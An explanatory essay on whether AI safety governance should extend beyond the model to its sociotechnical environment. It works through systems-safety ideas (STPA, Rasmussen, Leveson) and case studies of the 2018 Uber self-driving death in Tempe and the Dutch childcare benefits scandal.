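# Whether AI safety governance should extend to the whole sociotechnical environment of a system

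## What counts as the system and what counts as its environment

AI safety governance is the body of laws, standards, company policies and public institutions meant to keep AI from causing harm. People who work on it disagree about how far it should reach. Some would concentrate on the AI itself, including how its makers train it, test it and add safeguards. Others argue that harm depends as much on who uses the AI, under what rules and alongside what other machines, so governance has to cover those too.

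Suppose two hospitals buy the same program, which scans patients' records and raises an alarm at signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one hospital, a nurse receives every alarm, examines the patient and calls a doctor. In the other, the alarms appear on a screen that nobody is assigned to watch, and the doctors, trusting the program, have stopped checking for sepsis themselves. Patients in the second hospital are worse off than before the purchase, even though both hospitals run identical code.

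The two hospitals are invented, but Duke University Hospital in North Carolina runs such a program, called Sepsis Watch. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief by Chen and Metcalf from the research institute Data & Society, describes what researchers found there. The designers had modelled the diagnostic skill of physicians but had not considered that nurses and technicians would do most of the work of using the program and interpreting its output. It became effective partly because the staff rebuilt their routines around it.

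### The terms

A model is the trained network, apart from any product or use. An AI system is a model together with the software, tools, data and safeguards it runs with. Its environment is everything outside it that affects whether its use causes harm, including users, organisations, laws, infrastructure and other technology. A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and machines whose joint behaviour produces an outcome. One example is a hospital's sepsis program together with the ward staff and the hospital's rule about who answers an alarm.

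Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use "AI system" more broadly in *Unsafe at any AUC*, applying it to the whole deployed arrangement, including procurement, staff incentives and "political-economic forces". This usage makes it true by definition that an AI system's safety depends on incentives, which in the narrower usage is a factual claim that could turn out false.

An analyst sets the system boundary by choosing what to assess and what to take as given. In the *STPA Handbook*, a hazard analysis manual for engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advise drawing the boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. They define a loss as an outcome that the analysis is meant to prevent, such as death, pollution or a leak of sensitive information, and a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case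 environmental conditions.

Their example is a nuclear power plant. People may die if the plant releases radioactive material, if a city lies nearby and if the wind blows towards it. Engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over the city. They can control the release, so the release is the hazard. On a day when the wind carries the material away from people, there is a hazard and no loss of life. (The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* draws a looser line, between AI incidents, where harm has happened, and AI hazards, where it might.)

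Both sides of the argument about scope can find support in these definitions. Under the advice about control, the boundary depends on who draws it. An engineer takes the position of the city as given, but a planning authority that can refuse permission for new houses does not. Similarly, a legislature would draw a much wider boundary than a software company would. The worst-case clause supports a narrower scope, because an analyst who assumes the worst possible environment does not need to govern it, only to keep the system out of any state that would be dangerous there.

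Governance means steering conduct through rules, institutions and incentives, whether by a state, an industry body or a company. Some critics object that the word implies control that nobody has. Leveson and Thomas class regulation, insurance, culture and the courts as "social controls", and treat them as safety measures alongside engineering ones such as interlocks and backup parts.

### Where the idea comes from

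The word "socio-technical" comes from research on British coal mining. In 1949, output in the newly nationalised mines was not keeping pace with mechanisation, absenteeism averaged 20 per cent, and men were leaving for the factories. Eric Trist was then at the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on human relations. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls that his colleague Ken Bamforth, a former miner, returned from his old colliery in South Yorkshire with news of a seam where the men worked differently. The usual mechanised method, "longwall" mining, brought many men together, gave each of them one task and left supervisors to coordinate them. In the new seam, small groups exchanged roles and shifts among themselves and needed very little supervision. Absenteeism was low, accidents were few and productivity was high.

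Small teams of that kind had been common until mechanisation broke them up, the change that Trist and Bamforth examined in their 1951 study. In *Socio-Technical Approach*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues trace the practice of treating each production unit as a single socio-technical system back to that study. The seam was not a clean experiment, because better roof control had made a different way of cutting coal possible there, so the technology had changed along with the organisation. Trist concluded from it that output and job satisfaction depend on how well the people and the equipment suit each other. The early theorists also used the term more narrowly than most people do now. Trist's colleague Fred Emery proposed to keep it for organisations that depend directly on their equipment for what they produce, which leaves out bodies whose business is norms and values. Today's writers on AI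 routinely include laws and regulators in the sociotechnical system.

Accidents led researchers to apply this line of thought to safety. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies have so many hidden interactions, and spread failures so quickly, that serious accidents are a normal product of the system. Kroll and colleagues explain the word "normal" by reasoning that if the designers had foreseen the behaviour, they would probably have redesigned the system to rule it out.

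Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, treats safety as a problem of control across a hierarchy. Government is at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, then the company, its management and its staff, with the hazardous process at the bottom. Laws, rules and plans pass down through these layers, and reports and reviews pass up. Rasmussen objected that lawyers, economists, psychologists and engineers each studied only one layer. Competition pushes people at every level to save money and effort, and ordinary practice drifts towards the edge of what is safe. Local fixes often disappointed Rasmussen's group because people adapted to them in ways the group had not predicted. This counts against fixing only the machine, but Rasmussen also thought that rules handed down from the top work badly in a fast-changing society, where technology changes faster than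 management and legislation is slower still.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, killing 193 people, in an accident that shows how the layers interact. The ship was off her normal route. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach one of her decks at high spring tides, so the crew filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. To keep to the schedule, the first officer returned to the wheelhouse before the bow doors were shut. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no indicator light. The car deck had no dividers, so the water that came in ran to one side. Leveson (2012) notes in *Engineering a Safer World* that a sister ship had made the same crossing with her doors open a few years earlier and arrived safely.

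Rasmussen used court reports from Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl to argue that such accidents come from drift under cost pressure. All four cases were selected after the disaster had happened, so they do not show how many firms under the same pressure drifted just as far without an accident.

### Every part works and the whole fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, gave the idea its usual formulation, that safety is an emergent property. An emergent property arises from how a system's parts interact, so examining the parts one at a time will not reveal it. A machine's weight is not emergent, because it is the sum of the weights of its parts.

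The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows that safety requires more than each component meeting its specification. The lander's software had to cut the descent engines at touchdown, which sensors in the legs were meant to detect. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced spurious signals, as they normally did. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, and they wrote the program accordingly. Both the legs and the software met their specifications, but the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

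Leveson and Thomas describe a more everyday case from Washington State, where car ferries link the islands to the mainland. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

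These two failures have the same form but call for different remedies. One project built the whole lander, and a better requirement for the software, telling it to ignore the legs until they had finished unfolding, might have saved it. The interaction ran through the whole craft and the repair was still a small one in a single part. With the rental cars there was no common designer. The car company had no reason to think about ferries, and the ferry operator had no say over car alarms. A case like that gives more support to people who want somebody to look beyond the boundary of the product. (Zeebrugge is less pure than either, because the man whose job it was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin.)

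### Three positions

The narrow view is that safety governance should concentrate on the model or the AI system. This view underlies much of the technical research on AI safety. Kroll and colleagues, who oppose the view, fairly describe this research as training models towards desired behaviour, "red teaming" (in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour), and filtering dangerous output. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) cites California's bill SB 1047 as a legislative example. The bill aimed to stop certain models from causing mass casualties or great financial damage, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. There are practical reasons for the narrow view. A developer is easy to identify, others can repeat a test of a model, and repairing a defect before release fixes it for every hospital and bank that uses the product.

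Kroll and colleagues, Chen and Metcalf, and the philosopher Seth Lazar support the wide view, in which safety governance covers the environment too. Lazar argued at a Stanford meeting for combining deep technical work with an equally serious understanding of incentives and power (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*). None of them would drop the technical work. Kroll and colleagues say good test results are necessary but not enough to establish safety on their own. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that one subsystem's record in a military tanker aircraft was enough evidence to accept it in the new airliner. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, pilots did not know about the differences, and the whole fleet was grounded for more than a year after fatal crashes.

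Some of this disagreement is about which harms count. Wang contrasts SB 1047 with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination in ordinary use as a safety matter, and observes that a model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Someone who fears that a malicious user will get help with a weapon has good reason to examine the model, since malicious users will not submit to an assessment. If the concern is unfair welfare decisions, however, they have to examine the office that makes them.

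The middle position is to choose, for each risk, the level at which a measure will do most good. No school of thought is organised around it, but the principle is old in accident prevention. *Engineering a Safer World* credits William Haddon, a physician who worked on road injuries, with the argument that countermeasures should be prioritised by how much they will reduce future losses, not by the relative importance of causes. Effort should go to factors that are easy to change, that prevent large classes of accident and that are within one's control. The International AI Safety Report 2026 leans towards this position. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it finds that technical safeguards are improving but have significant limitations, and gives a critical role to societal resilience, the capacity to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt. *The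 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* at least distinguishes the levels, listing system evaluations, system safety assessment and downstream impact assessment as separate lines of research.

Haddon's rule is harder to apply to AI than to roads. It requires some idea of how many losses each measure would prevent, which is easier to get for roads because there are statistics on road deaths. The rule can also lead people back to the narrow view without their noticing, because the factor a developer controls most will nearly always be the model.

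### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for a wide scope usually make a causal claim that the environment contributes to harm. They add an assessment claim that whoever judges the safety of an AI system should also examine its environment, and conclude with a governance claim that some authority should regulate that environment for the sake of AI safety.

Chen and Metcalf move from a causal claim to a claim about governance within a few pages. Their hospital case shows that nurses' work helped determine whether the sepsis program succeeded. They then conclude that a sociotechnical perspective "expands the scope of responsibility", making developers, deployers (the organisations that put an AI system to use) and regulators all accountable for how machines reshape social systems. The Duke study is decent evidence for the causal claim, but it doesn't establish which of the three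 should be responsible for a nurse's workload, or whether any of them would handle that responsibility well.

Part of a system's environment can contribute to harm and belong in a safety assessment even if nobody governs it. In the nuclear plant example, wind helps cause the deaths and a careful assessment allows for it, but no authority governs it. A legislature can also govern part of the environment without assessing the system, for example by tightening the fraud laws that already govern part of every chatbot's environment.

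Moving from what caused an accident to what should be governed does the most harm when responsibility has to be assigned. Leveson separates investigating an accident to learn from it from investigating it to assign blame, and calls blame "the enemy of safety". That is sound advice for an engineer who wants to find every contributing factor, but a court still has to decide who pays, and a regulator still has to know whom to inspect. A long list of causes does not settle either question, so critics of the wide view suspect that it lets the responsible party avoid being held to account.

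The following nine cases, from a fatal car accident to a proposal for a narrower scope, test these claims. The causal claim fails in a given case if the same harm would have followed in any setting. The assessment claim holds only if examining the environment could have revealed the danger in time, at a cost that somebody would bear. The governance claim requires much more. An authority must have the legal power, information and staff to change the environment, and there must be some reason to expect that to work better than changing the AI system.

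## The 2018 self-driving car death in Tempe, Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency, had a television show streaming on her phone.

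The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, a US federal agency, investigates transport accidents to find their causes and recommend changes. Its rules keep it from deciding who was at fault.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving software and with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other) and used the class to predict where the object would go. It predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane and that an object classed as "other" would stay where it was. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever an object's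 class changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been.

Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
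| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Standing still, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed the car not to brake for the first second of an emergency, because the company feared that false alarms would cause needless hard braking. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no sound or light to signal that it had begun.

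The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road, and had ruled out hard braking if it would only soften a collision without preventing it. So the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum, longer than it had left when the software detected the emergency, so removing the pause alone would not have allowed maximum braking before impact.

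Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo had left the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber's installation switched them off whenever its own software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank two competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own equipment switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

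### The operator, the company and the state

Vasquez looked down towards her phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and did not look up for five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software in control. The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency. People tend to stop watching a machine that rarely fails, and they become less likely to notice a failure as failures become rarer.

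Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet, and this let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones and dismissed nine. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

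The median where Herzberg crossed had an X-shaped brick pattern that looked like a footpath, along with signs telling people not to cross. The nearest crosswalk was about 115 metres away. After her death, the city replaced the bricks with rocks and added more signs. The NTSB could not determine how she had reached the median, and it did not list the bricks as a cause.

Arizona set no special conditions for companies that tested with a person in the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By late 2019 it had received 16, though California alone had issued test permits to 62 companies.

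The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising operators poorly and lacking adequate measures against complacency, and it traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It named two further factors, Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine.

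### The crash as a control problem

These facts can also be analysed with Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes it as treating accidents as a problem of control rather than of failure. An analyst starts with a constraint that should have held, such as "the car must not drive towards a person it cannot avoid", and looks for the controllers that should have enforced it. A controller may be software, a person, a company or a regulator. The controllers form a hierarchy like Rasmussen's, called the control structure, in which commands pass down and feedback passes up. Each controller also relies on a process model, which represents the state of whatever it controls. According to Leveson, accidents often happen when that model is wrong.

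The related hazard analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), applies these ideas before anything has gone wrong. Analysts name the losses and hazards, map the control structure, list the ways each control action could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. A companion method, CAST, is for accidents that have already happened, as *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes, but going through the steps of STPA can show what Uber might have found in advance. Researchers still use STPA. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to the danger that people lose control of AI systems, and others have applied it to public algorithms. The NTSB used neither STPA nor CAST to investigate the Tempe crash, though its findings supply most of what an analyst would need.

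The loss is the death or injury of anyone on the road. One hazard is that the car is heading for a person with too little room to stop or swerve. Another is that the car is driving itself while nobody watches the road. This was dangerous because the software was unfinished, as Uber knew. The second hazard had also occurred about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, when Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Nobody was crossing then, so the hazard led to no loss, as at the nuclear plant on a day when the wind blows away from the city.

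The moving car is at the bottom of the control structure. The software and the operator can both steer and brake it. Uber's managers decide how the software behaves and how many people sit in the car. The state and federal governments can set conditions for the company.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Missing feedback | Assumption that did not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Did not brake while a person was crossing ahead | Herzberg's earlier positions, lost at each change of class | People do not set out to cross away from crosswalks |
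| Operator | Did not brake or steer in time | A warning when the software registered an emergency | The car can manage this road |
| Uber's managers | Removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's brakes | Regular review of the camera footage | An attentive operator will catch what the software misses |
| Arizona | Let testing go ahead without reviewing a safety plan | An application from the company | A test car with a person inside is much like any other car |
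| NHTSA | Required no safety assessment | Reports from most companies | Voluntary guidance is enough for now |

The last column is partly inference, since nobody recorded what Vasquez or the officials believed.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe, and the Tempe crash included an example of each. A necessary action may be missing, as when the software did not brake. An action may create danger, as switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking did. An action may come at the wrong time, like the alarm that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, or last for the wrong length of time, like the one-second pause that began 1.2 seconds before impact.

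The strangest gap in the feedback was inside Uber. Its software made no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks, although its trainers taught operators to expect them and rehearsed such encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies. Operators told the NTSB that they met such people routinely. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, pointed out that nearly three quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and more than 70 per cent between intersections.

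This analysis is easier with hindsight. An analyst at Uber in 2017 would have produced a much longer table, and nothing in it would have shown which row described a failure that would kill someone. Kroll and colleagues, who favour STAMP, warn that the more detailed such an analysis becomes, the greater the risk that people will assume a system is safe because it passed.

### Which fixes need a wider boundary

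Someone who examined only the driving software could have found its main defects. After the crash, Uber revised the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

A slightly wider boundary, around the whole car, also includes Volvo's braking system, the one-second pause and the missing warning. These are all still parts of the AI system, so the narrow view covers them too. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had removed the pause, allowed hard braking even when it would only soften a collision, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. The speed of these changes suggests that Uber's priorities had been a bigger obstacle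 than the engineering.

The remaining fixes are visible only if the system is defined to include the people and institutions around the car. Uber put a second person back in the front seat. It installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds, and it set up a safety department independent of the developers. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit.

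The evidence is better for the narrow fixes. Both simulations gave a definite result, although each came from a company with an interest in it. Nobody has a comparable figure for the effect of a safety department or a state permit, and the NTSB conceded that no comprehensive study had measured whether state rules on testing work. For example, California required special training, active monitoring and no paying passengers for tests with an operator on board, but Uber's operation in Tempe already met those conditions on paper. Pennsylvania's guidance, written after the crash and partly because of it, addresses the problem more directly. Above 25 mph, it calls for either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. The guidance is voluntary, though every company testing there had applied for a permit.

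On the other hand, the wider fixes protect against more than one kind of failure. Teaching the software about people who cross between intersections protects those people, but an attentive operator can also respond to a fallen mattress, a child on a scooter, or whatever else the developers have left out. Haddon's rule favours measures that prevent large classes of accident, so the second operator looks like a good investment for a company testing unfinished software.

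Adding layers of safety controls does not always make a system safer. Kroll and colleagues report a long dispute among safety researchers over whether extra controls reduce risk or create new risk by adding complexity. The Tempe crash gives some support to the second view, because Volvo's brakes and Uber's software were each meant to prevent collisions but interfered with each other. Leveson argues, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that a new control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and check it against that model. Uber's later work with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority was a small example of this approach.

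The Tempe crash is a strong case for assessing more than the machine. The danger was visible beforehand in footage that Uber already owned, and watching more of it would have taken little effort. The case for extending governance is more mixed. Authorities already had the necessary powers, and Arizona's governor had Uber's testing in the state suspended within eight days of the crash. It is less clear that Arizona's transport department would have noticed the problem in an application form.

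### Component performance and safety

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The first is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." The loss of the Mars Polar Lander showed that it is not sufficient. Dobbe's example is software that predicts crime. Developers may adjust its output to be fair by some statistical measure, but if the police keep making more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, those arrests become the data for the next version. High reliability is not necessary either, because other parts of the system can catch a component's mistakes.

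Kroll and colleagues make a similar argument from the history of disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model tells two classes apart.) They argue that tests of a component reflect the conditions the testers thought of, while disasters tend to come from interactions and from organisational habits, such as constant haste or a dislike of bad news. Their example is an American model that chose patients for extra care, using past spending to measure how ill they were. Less is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been worried about bias.

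Large internet firms already work this way to prevent outages, which Kroll and colleagues offer as an answer to the complaint that software companies cannot. In site reliability engineering, managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and delay new features when a service exceeds it. Uber had no such limit for its operators, and dealt with the 18 phone users one at a time. But Kroll and colleagues admit that the method depends on managers committing themselves to it, and that outside pressure is needed where safety conflicts with a firm's interests. Committing is easier with outages because they cost the firm money immediately.

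Tempe is an awkward example for the claim that good components are not enough to make a system safe, because Uber's driving software was defective. It had more than five seconds to identify a woman walking across a road and never did. A defender of the narrow view can fairly say that a test with a few people crossing between intersections would have exposed the defect, and that Uber's revised software would have saved her. The Boeing 737 MAX is a better example, because a subsystem's good record in one aircraft gave regulators too little evidence about its safety in another.

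Kroll and colleagues might reply that nothing in the car malfunctioned. The software recorded no fault in itself or its sensors, and it paused, sounded the alarm and held back the brakes as Uber had designed it to, so it would have passed a check against its specification. That is true, but it counts only against a narrow view that takes the developer's specification as given. Independent testers could have written their own list of test situations without examining Uber's management.

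The crash gives more support to the other half of Leveson's lesson. The NTSB concluded that the risk from an unfinished driving system depends on the safeguards around it. Either Volvo's automatic braking or an attentive operator could probably have saved Herzberg with the software unchanged. Dobbe lists three of Leveson's principles for sharing control between people and machines, and Uber's design fell short on each. There should be more than one path to a safe state, but Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking. Operators should have time and feedback to act in steps, but Vasquez got an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. Errors should be visible before they do damage, but the tablet showed the route and the car's movement, not the software's repeated reclassification of what was in the road.

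Tests of the software alone would miss the effect of automation complacency. If each improvement makes the operator less watchful, better software can leave the car no safer, at least for a while. The result depends on whether the software improves faster than the operator's attention declines. This stops mattering once the car no longer needs a human backup, but Uber's cars in 2018 were far from that point.

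### Who answers for the death

The NTSB identified causes involving a driver, a company, a pedestrian and a state government. Critics of governing the whole sociotechnical environment object that such a list spreads blame so thinly that nobody is held accountable. Kroll and colleagues recognise this danger, which they call the problem of many hands, and accuse AI developers of exploiting it.

The prosecutors' decisions do not fit the objection very well. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to Polk, the prosecutor of neighbouring Yavapai County, because Maricopa's office had worked with Uber before (Polk, 2019). Polk found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", and her office gave no further reasons (Jones Day, 2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona programme (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent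 homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 (Shepardson, 2023), and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

So one person was prosecuted, and she had the least power over how Uber ran its tests. The NTSB's wide analysis cannot be why the company avoided charges, because Polk cleared Uber in March 2019 and the NTSB did not adopt its report until November.

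Kroll and colleagues call Vasquez a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The description is only half right. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends assuming that operators act in good faith, but Vasquez broke a rule she knew by having a show playing for the whole trip, and she told investigators she had been using the tablet, which the tablet's data contradicted. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded to the alarm, but a driver watching the road would not have needed it.

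One reply to the objection, from Leveson, is that investigating an accident to learn from it and investigating it to assign blame are separate tasks. American law separates them by barring NTSB accident reports from evidence in civil actions for damages. Dobbe adds that system safety has produced more effective ways to organise individual responsibility, especially where organisations also encourage people to share safety information, though it is sometimes mistaken for a way of shifting accountability from people to the system. Citing the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, Dobbe says that people need to feel safe to speak if they are to share such information. Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations, but an operator who admitted using a phone at the wheel could be dismissed. It also encouraged operators to report each other, but then removed the second operator from the car,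 who might have noticed a violation.

The separation is sound, but it only helps if somebody carries out the second task as thoroughly as the first. At Tempe, the inquiry into causes produced dozens of pages on Uber's management, while the public explanation for not prosecuting the company was one sentence long. A wide analysis can still make responsibility clear. Kroll and colleagues observe that organisations with good safety records spread safety work widely while making it clear who decides. Similarly, the NTSB addressed each of its six recommendations to a single body: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. The NTSB could not compel any of them to act, and when it published the recommendations, twenty months after Herzberg's death, other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

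## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the people and rules around the machine did most of the damage, whereas at Tempe they failed to stop the machine from doing it. For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays out benefits, made parents repay whole years of childcare allowance because of a missing signature or a small unpaid sum. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Many fell into debt, some lost their homes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. From 2013, the authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications to check.

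### The all-or-nothing rule

The allowance began in 2005, and by 2020 about 583,000 households received it. It covers up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for parents on low incomes, who must pay the rest. The state pays in advance, based on the parents' estimate, and calculates the final amount after the year ends. Until 2011 the authority's computer system was so poor that it sometimes checked a claim five years late.

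If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority cut their allowance for the whole year to zero. Article 26 of the benefits act then made them liable for "the entire amount of the recovery". Some families had received about €30,000 a year and had to return several years' worth. The poorest parents generally owed the most because they had received the largest allowances.

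One parent had paid €11,775.56 towards childcare that cost €11,891 in 2013. The authority set the year's allowance at zero because of the missing €115.44, about 1 per cent of the cost. The Council of State, the highest court for disputes of this kind, overturned that decision in April 2019 because the gap was so small.

Parliament had never asked for a rule that parents who had not paid their full share of childcare costs should lose the whole allowance. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry committee, traces the rule to 2009, when the tax authority asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero in such cases. The advocate called this "arguable" but saw room for a reduced allowance and recommended judging each case on its merits. The authority chose the strict reading because it believed the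 parents concerned were committing fraud, and later applied it to clerical errors too. Under Article 26, parents owe all of whatever the authority has to recover, but the article does not say that a small shortfall reduces an allowance to nothing. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts who advise the Council of Europe, concluded in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) that the strict reading was "not imperative".

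The statute did make lenient interpretation harder. In 2004 the Council of State's advisory division recommended a hardship clause that would have let the authority depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because an office handling so many payments had to process them mechanically. Parliament passed the act with only a narrow clause about the assets test.

A milder law would probably have prevented most of the harm, even with the same model. If repayment had been proportional to the error, the parent in the 2013 case would have lost about 1 per cent of the allowance, and a family could have survived the nuisance of a check. But a milder law would not have made the selection of families fair, and it would have helped only if officials obeyed it. They broke even the strict law by stopping the allowances of whole groups of parents at once.

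### What the model did

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) described the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, its July 2020 report on the use of applicants' nationality. The tax authority trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Each month the model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare centre, to give every application a score between 0 and 1. Officials then checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand.

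One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The regulator found it in the model's scorecards from March 2016 until October 2018, and the tax authority admitted using it since 2013. Nationality is somewhat relevant to eligibility, because foreigners qualify for the allowance only if they live in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. It treated foreign citizenship itself as a sign of risk, which the regulator found discriminatory and unlawful.

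Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the use of the model racial profiling. In a written answer to the lower house of parliament, the government replied that the benefits office had no data on ethnicity and had not actively selected people by ethnicity, surname or place of birth. This does not rule out racial profiling, because citizenship can serve as a proxy for ethnicity even when no one records ethnicity.

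Reviewing the model alone would have caught this part of the harm. Anyone who opened a scorecard could have seen the nationality indicator, without knowing anything about benefits law or the courts. But the review would have had to look for discrimination, because the tax authority might well have kept the indicator if it had tested only for accuracy. It removed the indicator in 2018 only because nationality no longer helped predict errors. Amnesty found that the tax authority had not assessed human rights risks before it started using the model.

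Removing nationality from the model earlier would have made the selection fairer, but officials would still have checked 100 applications a month, with other parents replacing some of the foreign ones. Any parent with a small error would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule. A more accurate model could even have made things worse. The authority had built the model to find incorrect applications, which are far more common than fraudulent ones, so a perfect model would have sent more parents with trivial errors to officials who treated them as cheats.

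The model also seems not to have flagged most of the victims. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent about 7,200 to officials between 2013 and the end of 2018, whereas 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by mid-2021. The comparison is rough, because the tax authority also aimed to check every application scoring above 0.8, and one check could lead to repayment demands covering several years. Still, the all-or-nothing rule was four years older than the model, and Amnesty itself calls the model "a small but important" aspect of the scandal.

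Norway had a similar scandal, though the Venice Commission's account of it mentions no algorithm. For years Norway's welfare agency misread European law and wrongly required people on certain benefits to stay in the country. It made wrongful repayment claims against many of them, and some went to prison for fraud. Prosecutors and courts, including the Supreme Court, had largely relied on the agency's interpretation.

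### The officials who acted on the scores

An official who received a high-scoring application could not see why the model had selected it, but could hold back payment and ask for documents. Amnesty reports that when parents asked which document was missing, the authority often gave no answer.

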